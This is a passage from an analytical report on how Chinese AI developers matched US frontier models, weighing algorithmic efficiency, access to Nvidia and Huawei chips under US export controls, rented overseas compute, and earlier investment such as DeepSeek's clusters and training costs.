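According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek kept V3's general mixture-of-experts design and still trained the model to predict more than one token ahead. It changed how the router scores experts and dropped the limit on how many machines a token could be sent to. It also put experts in the first few layers, where V3 had none. In those layers, a fixed rule rather than a learned router assigns tokens to experts.

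*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a more extreme design. The model has 552 billion parameters in its main network but uses only 8 billion per token when reading a prompt and 16 billion when writing. Most of the prompt skips the full calculation in the second half of the network, and several layers share one store of keys and values. These changes mainly reduce the computing resources needed for long documents, which helps a company serve more customers from the same chips. They explain little of how the company reached a given level of capability.

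Moonshot's Kimi K3 has about four times as many parameters as DeepSeek's R1. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that Moonshot, unlike DeepSeek, didn't price its model as a discount product. Prices depend on profit margins as well as costs, but K3's size alone suggests that it owed more of its progress to scale than K2 did, so it is a poor example of algorithmic efficiency.

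### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of the general rate of progress range from about 3× to 60× a year. A rate of 3× means a developer needs a third as much training compute to reach the same capability one year later. The last column of the table shows the saving over half a year at each rate.

| Source | Yearly gain | Range | Covers | Gain in six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | 1.7× |
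| Amodei | 4× | none given | Training methods, early 2025 | 2× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2–50× | Mostly pre-training | 2.4× |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10× | 2–50× | All training | 3.2× |
| MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) | 16× or 60× | best guess 20×, 2–200× | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 4× or 7.7× |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, based on research from 2024.

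The estimates differ partly because they don't all cover the same improvements. Ho and colleagues studied only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, so their 3× figure leaves out reasoning training and other later improvements. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, included them.

The studies also measure different things. MIRI's researcher chose a score on the Artificial Analysis index, listed the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, and measured how fast the compute requirement fell. That rate applies to followers reproducing an existing capability. Studies of progress at the frontier estimate how much more a developer could achieve with the same compute, which no one can observe directly.

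MIRI's calculation depends on very few models. The compute required fell by a factor of 2.1 a year at one score level and by almost 30,000 at another. The 60× figure is a weighted average that the extreme case pulls up, while the median is 16×. A commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result was largely due to two notoriously inefficient US models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Leaving them out lowered the average to 44× but didn't change the median, so 16× is the safer figure. Even that may be too high if newer models do better on the tests because their developers trained for them.

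The lower estimates have problems too. Ho and colleagues wrongly assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports that, after correcting for this, a critic calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower.

It is also unclear how much of the progress comes from algorithms. If efficiency improved 10× a year, V3 would need about a millionth of the compute that GPT-2, released six years earlier, would need to reach the same capability. Epoch AI finds this hard to believe given how similar the two models' designs are, and suspects that better data accounts for most of the gain. If so, the methods in DeepSeek's technical reports may explain less of its success than the reports' level of detail suggests.

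### Why catching up takes less compute

A follower knows the target is reachable and often knows roughly how the leader got there. It can use published methods and skip approaches that failed elsewhere. It can also distil a stronger "teacher" model. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

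Catching up is faster only in some respects. A MIRI researcher points out that extra compute may bring diminishing gains at the frontier, which would make better methods more valuable there than anywhere else.

At efficiency gains of 6× to 20× a year, a developer whose methods are only as good as everyone else's can match a six-month-old US model with 22% to 41% of that model's compute. For a three-month-old model, it needs 47% to 64%. Matches within three months should therefore be rare for a developer with much less compute than its US rivals, and Chinese developers managed only one in the record.

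A developer with average methods and a tenth of the compute would need nine to 15 months to catch up with a US frontier model. To catch up in six months, it would have to be two to four times as efficient as other developers at the time. A six-month match is therefore more unusual the less compute the Chinese developer had.

### Gains that appear only at scale

These calculations assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by removing well-known improvements from small language models one at a time. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the individual gains over an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced, gave 21.7×, but the improvements together yielded only 7.9×.

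By contrast, the benefit of switching from LSTMs to Transformers grew with compute. According to figures Epoch AI cites from the study, the gain was 6.3× at 10^15 FLOP and 26× at 3 × 10^16 FLOP, which means it grew by a factor of about 2.6 with each tenfold increase in compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023 and arrived at a total gain of 3,360× over LSTMs:

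- 352× from the switch to Transformers
- 3.7× from a better balance between model size and training data, known as Chinchilla scaling
- 2.6× from all the other improvements combined

The two changes whose benefits grow with compute account for 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale. If that is typical, developers with the most compute gain the most from new methods, and a Chinese developer can't fully make up for having fewer chips by copying those methods.

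The result is extrapolated far beyond the experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, about a thousandth of what V3 uses for a single token. It can't explain differences between Chinese and US developers since 2023, because both groups already used Transformers and could read the Chinchilla research. It matters for current catch-ups only if newer methods also work better at scale. Epoch AI cites one study in which improvements to reinforcement learning did.

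*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the finding but suggests another possible reason for it, which is that developers found methods suited to large scale because they expected to keep scaling up. If so, developers short of chips would look for methods that work well with the compute they have. DeepSeek's work on 8-bit arithmetic and communication fits this explanation, although even a company with plenty of chips would want cheaper training.

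### Are Chinese developers ahead of the trend?

The case for exceptional efficiency began with V3, whose final training run cost DeepSeek $5.6 million by its own accounting. Amodei replied that V3 was "on-trend at best". His argument has three steps:

1. Costs fall by about 4× a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less by the time DeepSeek trained V3.
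2. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount he put at a factor of two in compute.
3. A cost eight times lower would therefore have been normal.

He said only that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train. If it cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, a smaller reduction than his benchmark.

The second step is the weak point. In the January 2026 edition of the ECI, V3 scores 6.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although some of that lead may come from V3's later update. Without the factor of two, the normal saving would be three to four times, and V3 would be slightly ahead of the trend. Amodei was also judging a competitor in an essay that argued for stricter chip controls.

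His first step is no firmer, because nobody knows the trend well enough. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to 12 months before his essay. Over that period, costs would fall by a factor of 2.3 to 3 at Ho and colleagues' rate and by 5.6 to 10 at Epoch AI's. A fivefold saving is well ahead of the first rate but not of the second. V3 was an engineering achievement, but its cost doesn't show that DeepSeek was years ahead, or even many months.

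Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2, both from late 2025, improved on R1 at 56% to 58% of the pace of the US frontier, which gained 14 ECI points a year. Better methods alone could explain that pace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute of the largest models grows about 5× a year. If ECI scores rise steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, a developer whose compute stays constant while its methods improve by 6× to 10× a year should advance at 53% to 59% of the frontier's pace.

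The close agreement is partly luck, given how rough the inputs are. But the main uncertainties make Moonshot and DeepSeek look less efficient. If they did extra reinforcement learning, their compute wasn't constant. Epoch AI also notes that US models recently improved without much growth in training compute, so US methods may have been improving faster than this calculation assumes.

### Shared progress and company know-how

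Mertens and colleagues tested whether some developers are consistently more efficient than others. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, for models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their regression splits each score into the effects of training compute, release period and developer, plus a remainder specific to the model. It excludes reasoning models such as R1.

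They convert each effect into an equivalent amount of compute. In their data, ten times as much compute raises the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer by 0.789. DeepSeek's models score 0.282 higher on that scale than small developers' models with the same compute and release period. DeepSeek's compute factor is therefore 10^(0.282/0.789), or 2.3, which means small developers would need 2.3 times as much compute to match its models from the same period.

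Applying the same formula to their other published coefficients gives these factors:

| Developer | Country | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | China | 2.3× |
| Meta | US | 4.8× |
| Google | US | 6.2× |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 7.0× |
| Anthropic | US | 8.7× |
| OpenAI | US | 10.5× |
| 01.AI | China | 23× |
| Microsoft | US | 60.5× |

There is no sign of a Chinese advantage. DeepSeek, the company best known for efficiency, has the lowest factor of the ten major developers in the study. The figures for DeepSeek, OpenAI and Anthropic are too uncertain to distinguish from no advantage. Microsoft has a high factor, but it specialised in small models. Among models with above-average compute, the published coefficients imply that OpenAI is about four times as efficient as DeepSeek, but that difference is also within the margin of error.

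The study can't show how efficient V3 itself was, because it averages over all of a developer's models. Even after allowing for the developer, efficiency varied 41-fold between the best and worst tenth of models, so V3 could be an unusually efficient model from an average developer. The compute figures for closed US models are also outsiders' guesses, though the main results hold without them.

Methods that spread across the industry cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.5 between early 2023 and late 2024, or about 3.5× a year. In the regression, all of that gain came before mid-2024, so the yearly figure is only a rough average. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the shared gain was 11×. This may be one reason Chinese developers' early claims to have caught up were so often about mathematics.

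Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of the performance of the best models to the amount of compute. Methods mattered much more below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold among major developers. Shared progress and company know-how contributed about equally to that drop. Chinese models that match a US record half a year later are close to the frontier, so compute probably mattered more for them than for small, cheap models.

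Followers benefit from other developers' algorithmic progress only while it is shared. Amodei expected US companies to adopt DeepSeek's published techniques quickly, leaving DeepSeek with little lasting advantage from them. US developers publish less about their methods. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) warns that such secrecy could slow smaller developers substantially, although they would still catch up eventually as long as some progress reached everyone.

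## How much was due to the chips Chinese developers had?

Chinese developers had enough Nvidia chips to train models that matched US ones, but their US rivals had many times more for everything else. The shortage is easier to see in how many customers the Chinese developers could serve than in their final training runs. It is harder to say whether the shortage also explains why most matches took about half a year, because all the matches came after US export controls took effect.

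### What the US controls stopped and allowed

The controls began with a rule on 7 October 2022, according to *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports.

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that are both fast and well connected | Stops Nvidia's A100 and H100, but not the A800 and H800 |
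| October 2023 | Stricter limits on arithmetic speed | Stops the A800 and H800, but not the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Limits on high-bandwidth memory | Makes it harder for Huawei to build AI chips |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Stops the H20 |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review instead of presumed refusal | Opens the way for the H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for large overseas data centres with Chinese customers | Restricts renting chips abroad |

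Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to stay within the first US export limits. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, the two chips calculate about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchange data with other chips more slowly. Chinese companies could buy them for about a year. The slower connections matter in training, when thousands of chips have to share results. DeepSeek designed V3's training schedule to hide the delay.

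The October 2023 rule left Nvidia with the H20 to sell in China. The H20 has about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but unusually fast memory, so it is poor for training models but good for running them. The US lifted its H20 restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports. The January 2026 rule allows H200 sales with a 25% tariff and a volume cap, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. H200 orders were still unconfirmed when ChinaTalk made its count.

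From late 2023, companies based in China needed a licence to import controlled chips into any country (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*). But until November 2026, they could generally still rent chips in other countries.

### How many chips China has

For its count, ChinaTalk added up every source it could find. It measured chips in H100-equivalents (H100e). A chip's H100e value is its theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100.

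| Source | Estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| A100 and AMD MI250X, before the 2022 ban | 63,000 | |
| A800 and H800 | 155,000 | |
| H20 and AMD MI308X | 245,000 | |
| **All legal imports** | **463,000** | 395,000–570,000 |
| **Smuggled chips** | **452,000** | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Huawei Ascend | 701,000 | |
| Other Chinese chips | 203,000 | |
| **All Chinese chips** | **904,000** | 560,000–1.1 million |
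| **Capacity rented abroad** | **1,026,000** | 600,000–1.8 million |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | 1.8–4.8 million |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are listed companies that publish their accounts. The figure for rented capacity is the least reliable, because ChinaTalk added up the known clusters and then multiplied the total to allow for undiscovered ones. The largest known cluster is in Johor, Malaysia, where Oracle runs it for ByteDance.

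The lower and upper ends of the range for the total are roughly the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends. That would be right only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction, so the true 90% range is probably narrower. A second ChinaTalk article estimated how much compute China needs to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk considers its figure reliable only to within an order of magnitude.

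Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from under 20,000 to almost 800,000. ChinaTalk used that figure and added its own simulation for 2025. Its 2025 estimate rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100 equivalents while the work was under way, after US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

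Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) approached the total through 2025 from both ends of the trade:

- **Diversion.** Court cases and press investigations allege that about 282,000 H100e went missing or left legitimate supply chains. Supermicro and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for nine tenths of this. Epoch AI discounted the allegations for possible error and assumed that investigators had found about a quarter of all diversion. The result was 530,000 H100e.
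- **Resale.** Reporters who contacted sellers in China gave some idea of how many there were and how much each sold. Multiplying the two, and adding chips that bypass the open market, gave about 700,000 H100e.

Combining them gives an estimate of 660,000 H100e, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate is higher than ChinaTalk's partly because Epoch AI assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. The detection rate is mostly a guess, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Trade statistics offer some independent support. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

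China's share of the world's AI compute depends on which of these sources one includes. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts it at just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips. ChinaTalk's total is 14% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for the world. The two figures are compatible, since ChinaTalk's figures for legal imports and Huawei chips alone come to about 6%.

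Even the higher share is small once it is divided among many Chinese companies. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, OpenAI alone used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, about as much as ChinaTalk attributes to all of China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times more on compute in 2025 than the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

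### What the matching models needed

Final training runs have used a surprisingly small share of this stock of chips. The next table uses Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its ECI scores from January 2026. The chip counts assume a 90-day run in which each H100 operates at 35% of its theoretical peak of 10^15 16-bit operations per second. Grok is the model series of Elon Musk's company xAI.

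| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | H100s for 90 days | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 7,700 | 125.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Jan 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 1,500 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | Apr 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 129,000 | 138.7 |
| Grok 4 | Jul 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 184,000 | 147.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | Jul 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | Likely | 1,800 | 145.3 |
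| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 24,000 | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Sep 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | Speculative | 5,500 | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 1,500 | 145.1 |

GPT-5 took about 16 times as much compute as Kimi K2 Thinking and scored five points higher. That ratio could be far off, because the compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Epoch AI gives no compute figure for o1, o3 or the Gemini models that Chinese developers matched in 2025.

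More compute also doesn't guarantee a better model. xAI had far more chips than DeepSeek and used almost 90 times as much compute for Grok 3 as DeepSeek used for R1, but Grok 3 scored slightly lower.

China as a whole could easily have supplied the chips for the runs in the table. A run the size of R1's needs less than 0.1% of ChinaTalk's total, and one the size of GPT-5's needs about 1%. According to its technical report, DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, 2% of the number Nvidia legally sold to China. The second round of controls came too late to prevent that. Only a run like Grok 4's would have required a national effort, since it needs 7% of the total, including rented chips, in connected clusters.

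There are no reliable published estimates of training compute for the two most important Chinese models of 2026, but their sizes allow rough ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token, according to TokenFeed's *DeepSeek V4 closes the gap one trillion parameters at a time*. If DeepSeek trained it on as many tokens as V3, pre-training took about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 8.7 × 10^24 with twice as many tokens. To match Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5, DeepSeek would have needed more than 220 trillion tokens, 15 times as many as for V3. V4 Pro therefore probably took much less compute than GPT-5, unless its reinforcement learning used a very large amount.

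Kimi K3's training compute is harder to estimate because the number of parameters it uses per token is missing. If K3 uses the same share of its parameters per token as Kimi K2, it would use about 90 billion of its 2.8 trillion. Training it on as many tokens as K2 would then take about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the figure for Kimi K2 Thinking and a small fraction of GPT-5's. Training on more tokens would raise the compute proportionally.

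### Which chips trained the newest models?

The evidence suggests that DeepSeek trained V4 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed companies to export freely to China. US officials said the chips were smuggled. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that DeepSeek's V4 report, unlike its V3 report, doesn't mention the training chips.

Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published in November 2026, offers technical evidence based on the traces that a model's initial parameter values leave in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched for the hardware and settings that reproduce those traces. Six models that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had released since April 2026 matched Blackwell chips, while earlier models from the same companies matched Nvidia's previous generation. Tests on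 physical Blackwell chips confirmed the result for Kimi K3 and the smaller version of DeepSeek V4.

The method identifies only the hardware that created the model's initial values, so the developer could in principle have trained the model on different hardware. It also can't distinguish a Blackwell chip smuggled into China from one rented in Malaysia, and such renting was generally legal at the time.

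The distance between a developer's office and its rented chips hardly matters during training, because the chips mostly communicate with one another inside the data centre. ChinaTalk's doubt that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs is therefore unconvincing, since it rests on the time the signal takes to travel to China and back. Moonshot rents the chips it trains on and prefers overseas providers, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

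### Did Z.ai train GLM on Huawei chips?

China AI Dispatch's *The Dark Pool* states that Z.ai trained GLM-5.1 on 100,000 Huawei Ascend 910B chips. If this is true, a leading developer no longer needed Nvidia chips for its final training runs.

China has enough domestic chips to train a model like GLM-4.5, but getting them to work reliably is harder. It has acquired about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Bs, each rated at about a third of an H100. Running at 35% of their theoretical speed, 100,000 of them could repeat the training of GLM-4.5 (4.4 × 10^24 FLOP) in under a week. But in August 2025, DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, as Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports. Of 22 notable models built entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to WireScreen's *GPU & AI Compute Intelligence*.

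No one has independently confirmed the claim about GLM-5.1, and later events make it unlikely that Z.ai has stopped depending on US chips. A person familiar with the company told Reuters that the new limits on renting computing power abroad could delay its next flagship model. Those limits would not delay a developer that trained only on Huawei hardware in China. In VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says Z.ai and DeepSeek are working with Huawei on training systems, but calls 2027 the critical year for finding out whether such systems can sustain long training runs.

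Claims of this kind can also confuse running a model with training it. DeepSeek optimised V4 to run on Huawei chips, which doesn't mean that it trained V4 on them. The Hindustan Times opinion article *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* cited the claim that "Z.ai runs on only eight Nvidia H20 chips" as evidence against the controls. Eight H20s may be enough to run GLM-4.5 for a few users, but training it on them would take more than a century, even at full theoretical speed.

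Huawei also can't yet make enough chips to replace Nvidia's. It made about 200,000 Ascend 910Bs in 2024, when China legally imported around a million Nvidia chips, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. On paper, Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of AI compute by the end of 2025, but mostly because official H20 sales had stopped. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory.

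Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) describes controls on high-bandwidth memory. These controls matter because an AI chip needs this memory beside the processor to supply it with data, so Huawei can't finish a chip without it even if it has made the processor. Feith, in an article on the website of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, cites an estimate of 1% to 2% of US production for 2026. He argues for US dominance in AI, but his range is consistent with Epoch AI's.

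### Experiments and users suffer first

A developer uses its chips for the experiments that lead up to a final training run, for the run itself, and for serving users. The final run is the shortest of the three uses, lasting a few months, and the last one a developer would cut, because without it there is no new model.

Experiments are easier to cut. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* compares OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai and finds that most of their R&D compute spending goes to work other than final training runs, which users never see. A developer short of chips can test fewer designs, test them at a smaller scale, or wait for others to publish results. The damage appears later, as slower progress or a failed run that a larger experiment would have prevented. Followers lose less than leaders because they can copy tested methods.

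Unlike training, serving a model takes more compute as more people use it, because every answer requires additional computation. DeepSeek admitted that it didn't have the chips to offer V4 Pro to most customers. Such a shortage can also limit training, because a company that can't serve its customers earns less money to rent chips for the next model.

Publishing a model's parameters partly avoids the chip shortage, because others can run the model on their own chips. OpenAI's Dean Ball, quoted in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, attributes the Chinese preference for open models partly to this shortage. In the same article, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argues that a small lab with good judgement can train a frontier model on less compute but may lack the money to offer it to users.

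The ECI measures only the finished model, not how many people can use it or how many experiments the developer had to give up. Counting matches on the index therefore makes the chip shortage look less serious than it is.

### The restrictions of November 2026

The newest rule restricts the largest item in ChinaTalk's count. From 19 November 2026, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence to use controlled US chips if it gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is about 750 H100s. The limit also applies when companies rent through an intermediary or split the work across linked data centres.

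In 90 days, 750 H100s could perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, half of what training R1 took. A developer could therefore still train a model with as much compute as R1 in six months without the data centre needing a licence, but a model with as much compute as GPT-5 would take eight years.

The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except to qualifying US companies. Data centres that already had Chinese customers can continue for 90 days, until 17 February 2027, while they apply. BIS will decide case by case, so nobody yet knows how much capacity Chinese developers will lose.

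Reuters, citing anonymous sources, reported the first effects a week after the rule came into force. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but missed the date. Moonshot had released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. It expects the six-month interval between them to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas capacity, which would put Kimi K4 in mid-2027. Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia and was looking for chips in Europe.

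Tom's Hardware attributes the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 to reduced access to chips, but one of Reuters' sources said it was partly because US developers had got better at preventing distillation. The new rule could push the release back further, into 2027, but it can't explain much of the earlier delay, because it had been in force for only a week and existing rentals could continue.

Z.ai did release a smaller update that same week, GLM-5.4, built on an existing base model. In VOA's report, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects this pattern. Pre-training a new base model takes huge runs on connected chips, so limits on renting chips should delay flagships the most. Measures against distillation affect the later stages of training and should slow the updates between flagships.

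### Did the controls fail or work?

People who think the controls failed cite the Chinese models that have matched US ones. The Hindustan Times article called the controls a failure in August 2025, after GLM-4.5 was released. In July 2026, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese laboratories were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched GPT-5.3 Codex a little over five months after that model's release.

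Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, by contrast, thinks export controls helped the US gain its lead of about seven months. He says DeepSeek V4 shows how much Chinese developers still depend on US chips, including illegal ones, and he expects that closing the loopholes in the controls would extend the lead to years.

Both sides are partly right because they judge the controls by different goals. The controls didn't keep Chinese developers from training strong models, but they may have slowed them down. K3 doesn't contradict SemiAnalysis' statement if "the frontier" means the best US model, since K3 didn't match Fable 5 on the ECI.

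But a persistent gap doesn't show that export controls caused it. US companies would probably have bought far more chips than Chinese ones anyway, because they had more money. And when a Chinese model matches a US one, that doesn't show that chips are unimportant, since DeepSeek trained V3 on legal H800s and Moonshot probably trained K3 on Blackwells. The controls have had large holes so far, so the record is weak evidence about what would happen if those holes were closed.

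Chinese developers took longer to match the US records of 2025 than those of 2024. The ban on the H800 could explain this if it took a year or two to have an effect, as developers' existing chips fell behind newer ones. But US developers also sped up when they began training reasoning models, which could explain the longer delays even if the ban had no effect.

The next year or so should provide better evidence, because the November rule affects developers unequally. Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers, who combine Nvidia and Chinese chips at home. If BIS refuses most licences and Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind DeepSeek, rented chips were keeping the gap from widening. If both groups keep releasing flagships every six months and stay the same distance from the US frontier, rented chips mattered less than McGuire's argument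 implies. Chan says the real benchmark is whether a model trained entirely on Chinese chips can match the US frontier. If one did, it would show that the controls had lost much of their effect.

The comparison will be hard to interpret because US developers tightened their defences against distillation in the same months. Looking at which kinds of model are late may help to separate the two causes. If new base models are delayed while updates arrive on time, the chip rules are the more likely reason. If the updates also stop improving, losing access to US models' answers probably contributed.

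## How much was due to earlier investment?

Earlier investment largely determined which Chinese developers could match a US model. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covers only V3's final training, and the clusters, staff and earlier models behind it cost many times more. Investment explains the timing less well, because several companies spent heavily without being the first to match a US model.

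### What the $5.6 million covers

DeepSeek estimated the cost of V3's final training by multiplying the chip hours used by an assumed rent of $2 per H800 hour. It published the same calculation for R1 in September 2025, when a revised version of its R1 paper appeared in *Nature*. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* gave the result as $294,000, on top of the cost of V3.

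The table combines figures from *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). R1-Zero was an experimental model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, and DeepSeek used its answers to help prepare R1's training data.

| Stage | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3, training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
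| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero, reinforcement learning | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1, creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1, final training | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

V3 accounts for 95% of these hours, more than the 85% that Epoch AI's compute estimates imply. The difference probably comes from an early guess about the size of each reinforcement learning step. In January 2025, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that the reinforcement learning cost about $1 million, assuming that each step used 1,024 questions with 64 answers each. R1-Zero actually used 32 questions per step, with 16 answers each.

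The chip hours DeepSeek reported for V3 look credible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts 2.5 million from a general formula, close to the reported 2.8 million. Epoch AI calculated that the chips ran at about 23% of their theoretical speed, so if anything the reported number is high for a model of this design.

DeepSeek wrote that the $5.6 million excludes earlier research and trial runs on "architectures, algorithms, or data". It also excludes salaries. V3 was trained partly on the outputs of an early R1-type model, and the 5,000 hours of post-training are too few to include training that model. The R1 figure also omits trials on a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model and the work of the people who checked and rewrote training examples.

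The same accounting makes US models look cheap too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million H100 hours to train, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). At $2 an hour, that is $4.2 million, which leaves out what OpenAI spent learning how to build it.

The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, objects to such single figures in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on its own open model. For one stage of post-training, it tried four learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model), running each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Counting only one of those runs would omit 27,600 of the 36,900 chip hours. The institute says it has to repeat such searches for each new base model because theory can't yet predict the best settings.

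### DeepSeek's clusters and staff

DeepSeek's parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, began investing in AI chips well before ChatGPT. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes its second cluster, Fire-Flyer 2, which dates from 2021 and has 10,000 A100s. High-Flyer designed the cluster for models with fewer than a billion parameters, then added faster links between the chips when large language models arrived.

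The cluster cost about half as much as one built from Nvidia's standard servers and ran basic arithmetic tests at about 83% of the speed. Each server had one network card instead of nine. To compensate for the slower connections, the team wrote software that let chips calculate while data was still travelling. It also built its own file system and a program for scheduling jobs and recovering from faults. DeepSeek later overlapped communication with calculation again to cope with the H800's slower connections.

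Apart from the A100s, which count as hardware, this investment contributed software and experience. Two of the six people who built R1's reinforcement learning system are also credited as authors on the Fire-Flyer paper. DeepSeek also ran its trials for R1 on A100s, probably those in Fire-Flyer 2.

Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article, estimated the total spending in January 2025:

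- more than $500 million on AI chips since the company began
- about $1.6 billion on servers in total
- $944 million to operate them
- about 150 employees, with reported offers of over $1.3 million for the most promising candidates

These estimates come from outside the company. SemiAnalysis was confident only that hardware spending was well above $500 million, and its $1.6 billion figure depends on its belief that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. DeepSeek shared the chips with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading, and some were also used to serve customers.

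Patel and colleagues also suspected that DeepSeek had withheld R1's compute figure because it would reveal how many chips the company had. The later disclosure doesn't support this, because R1's reinforcement learning ran on 512 H800s, a quarter of the number used for V3.

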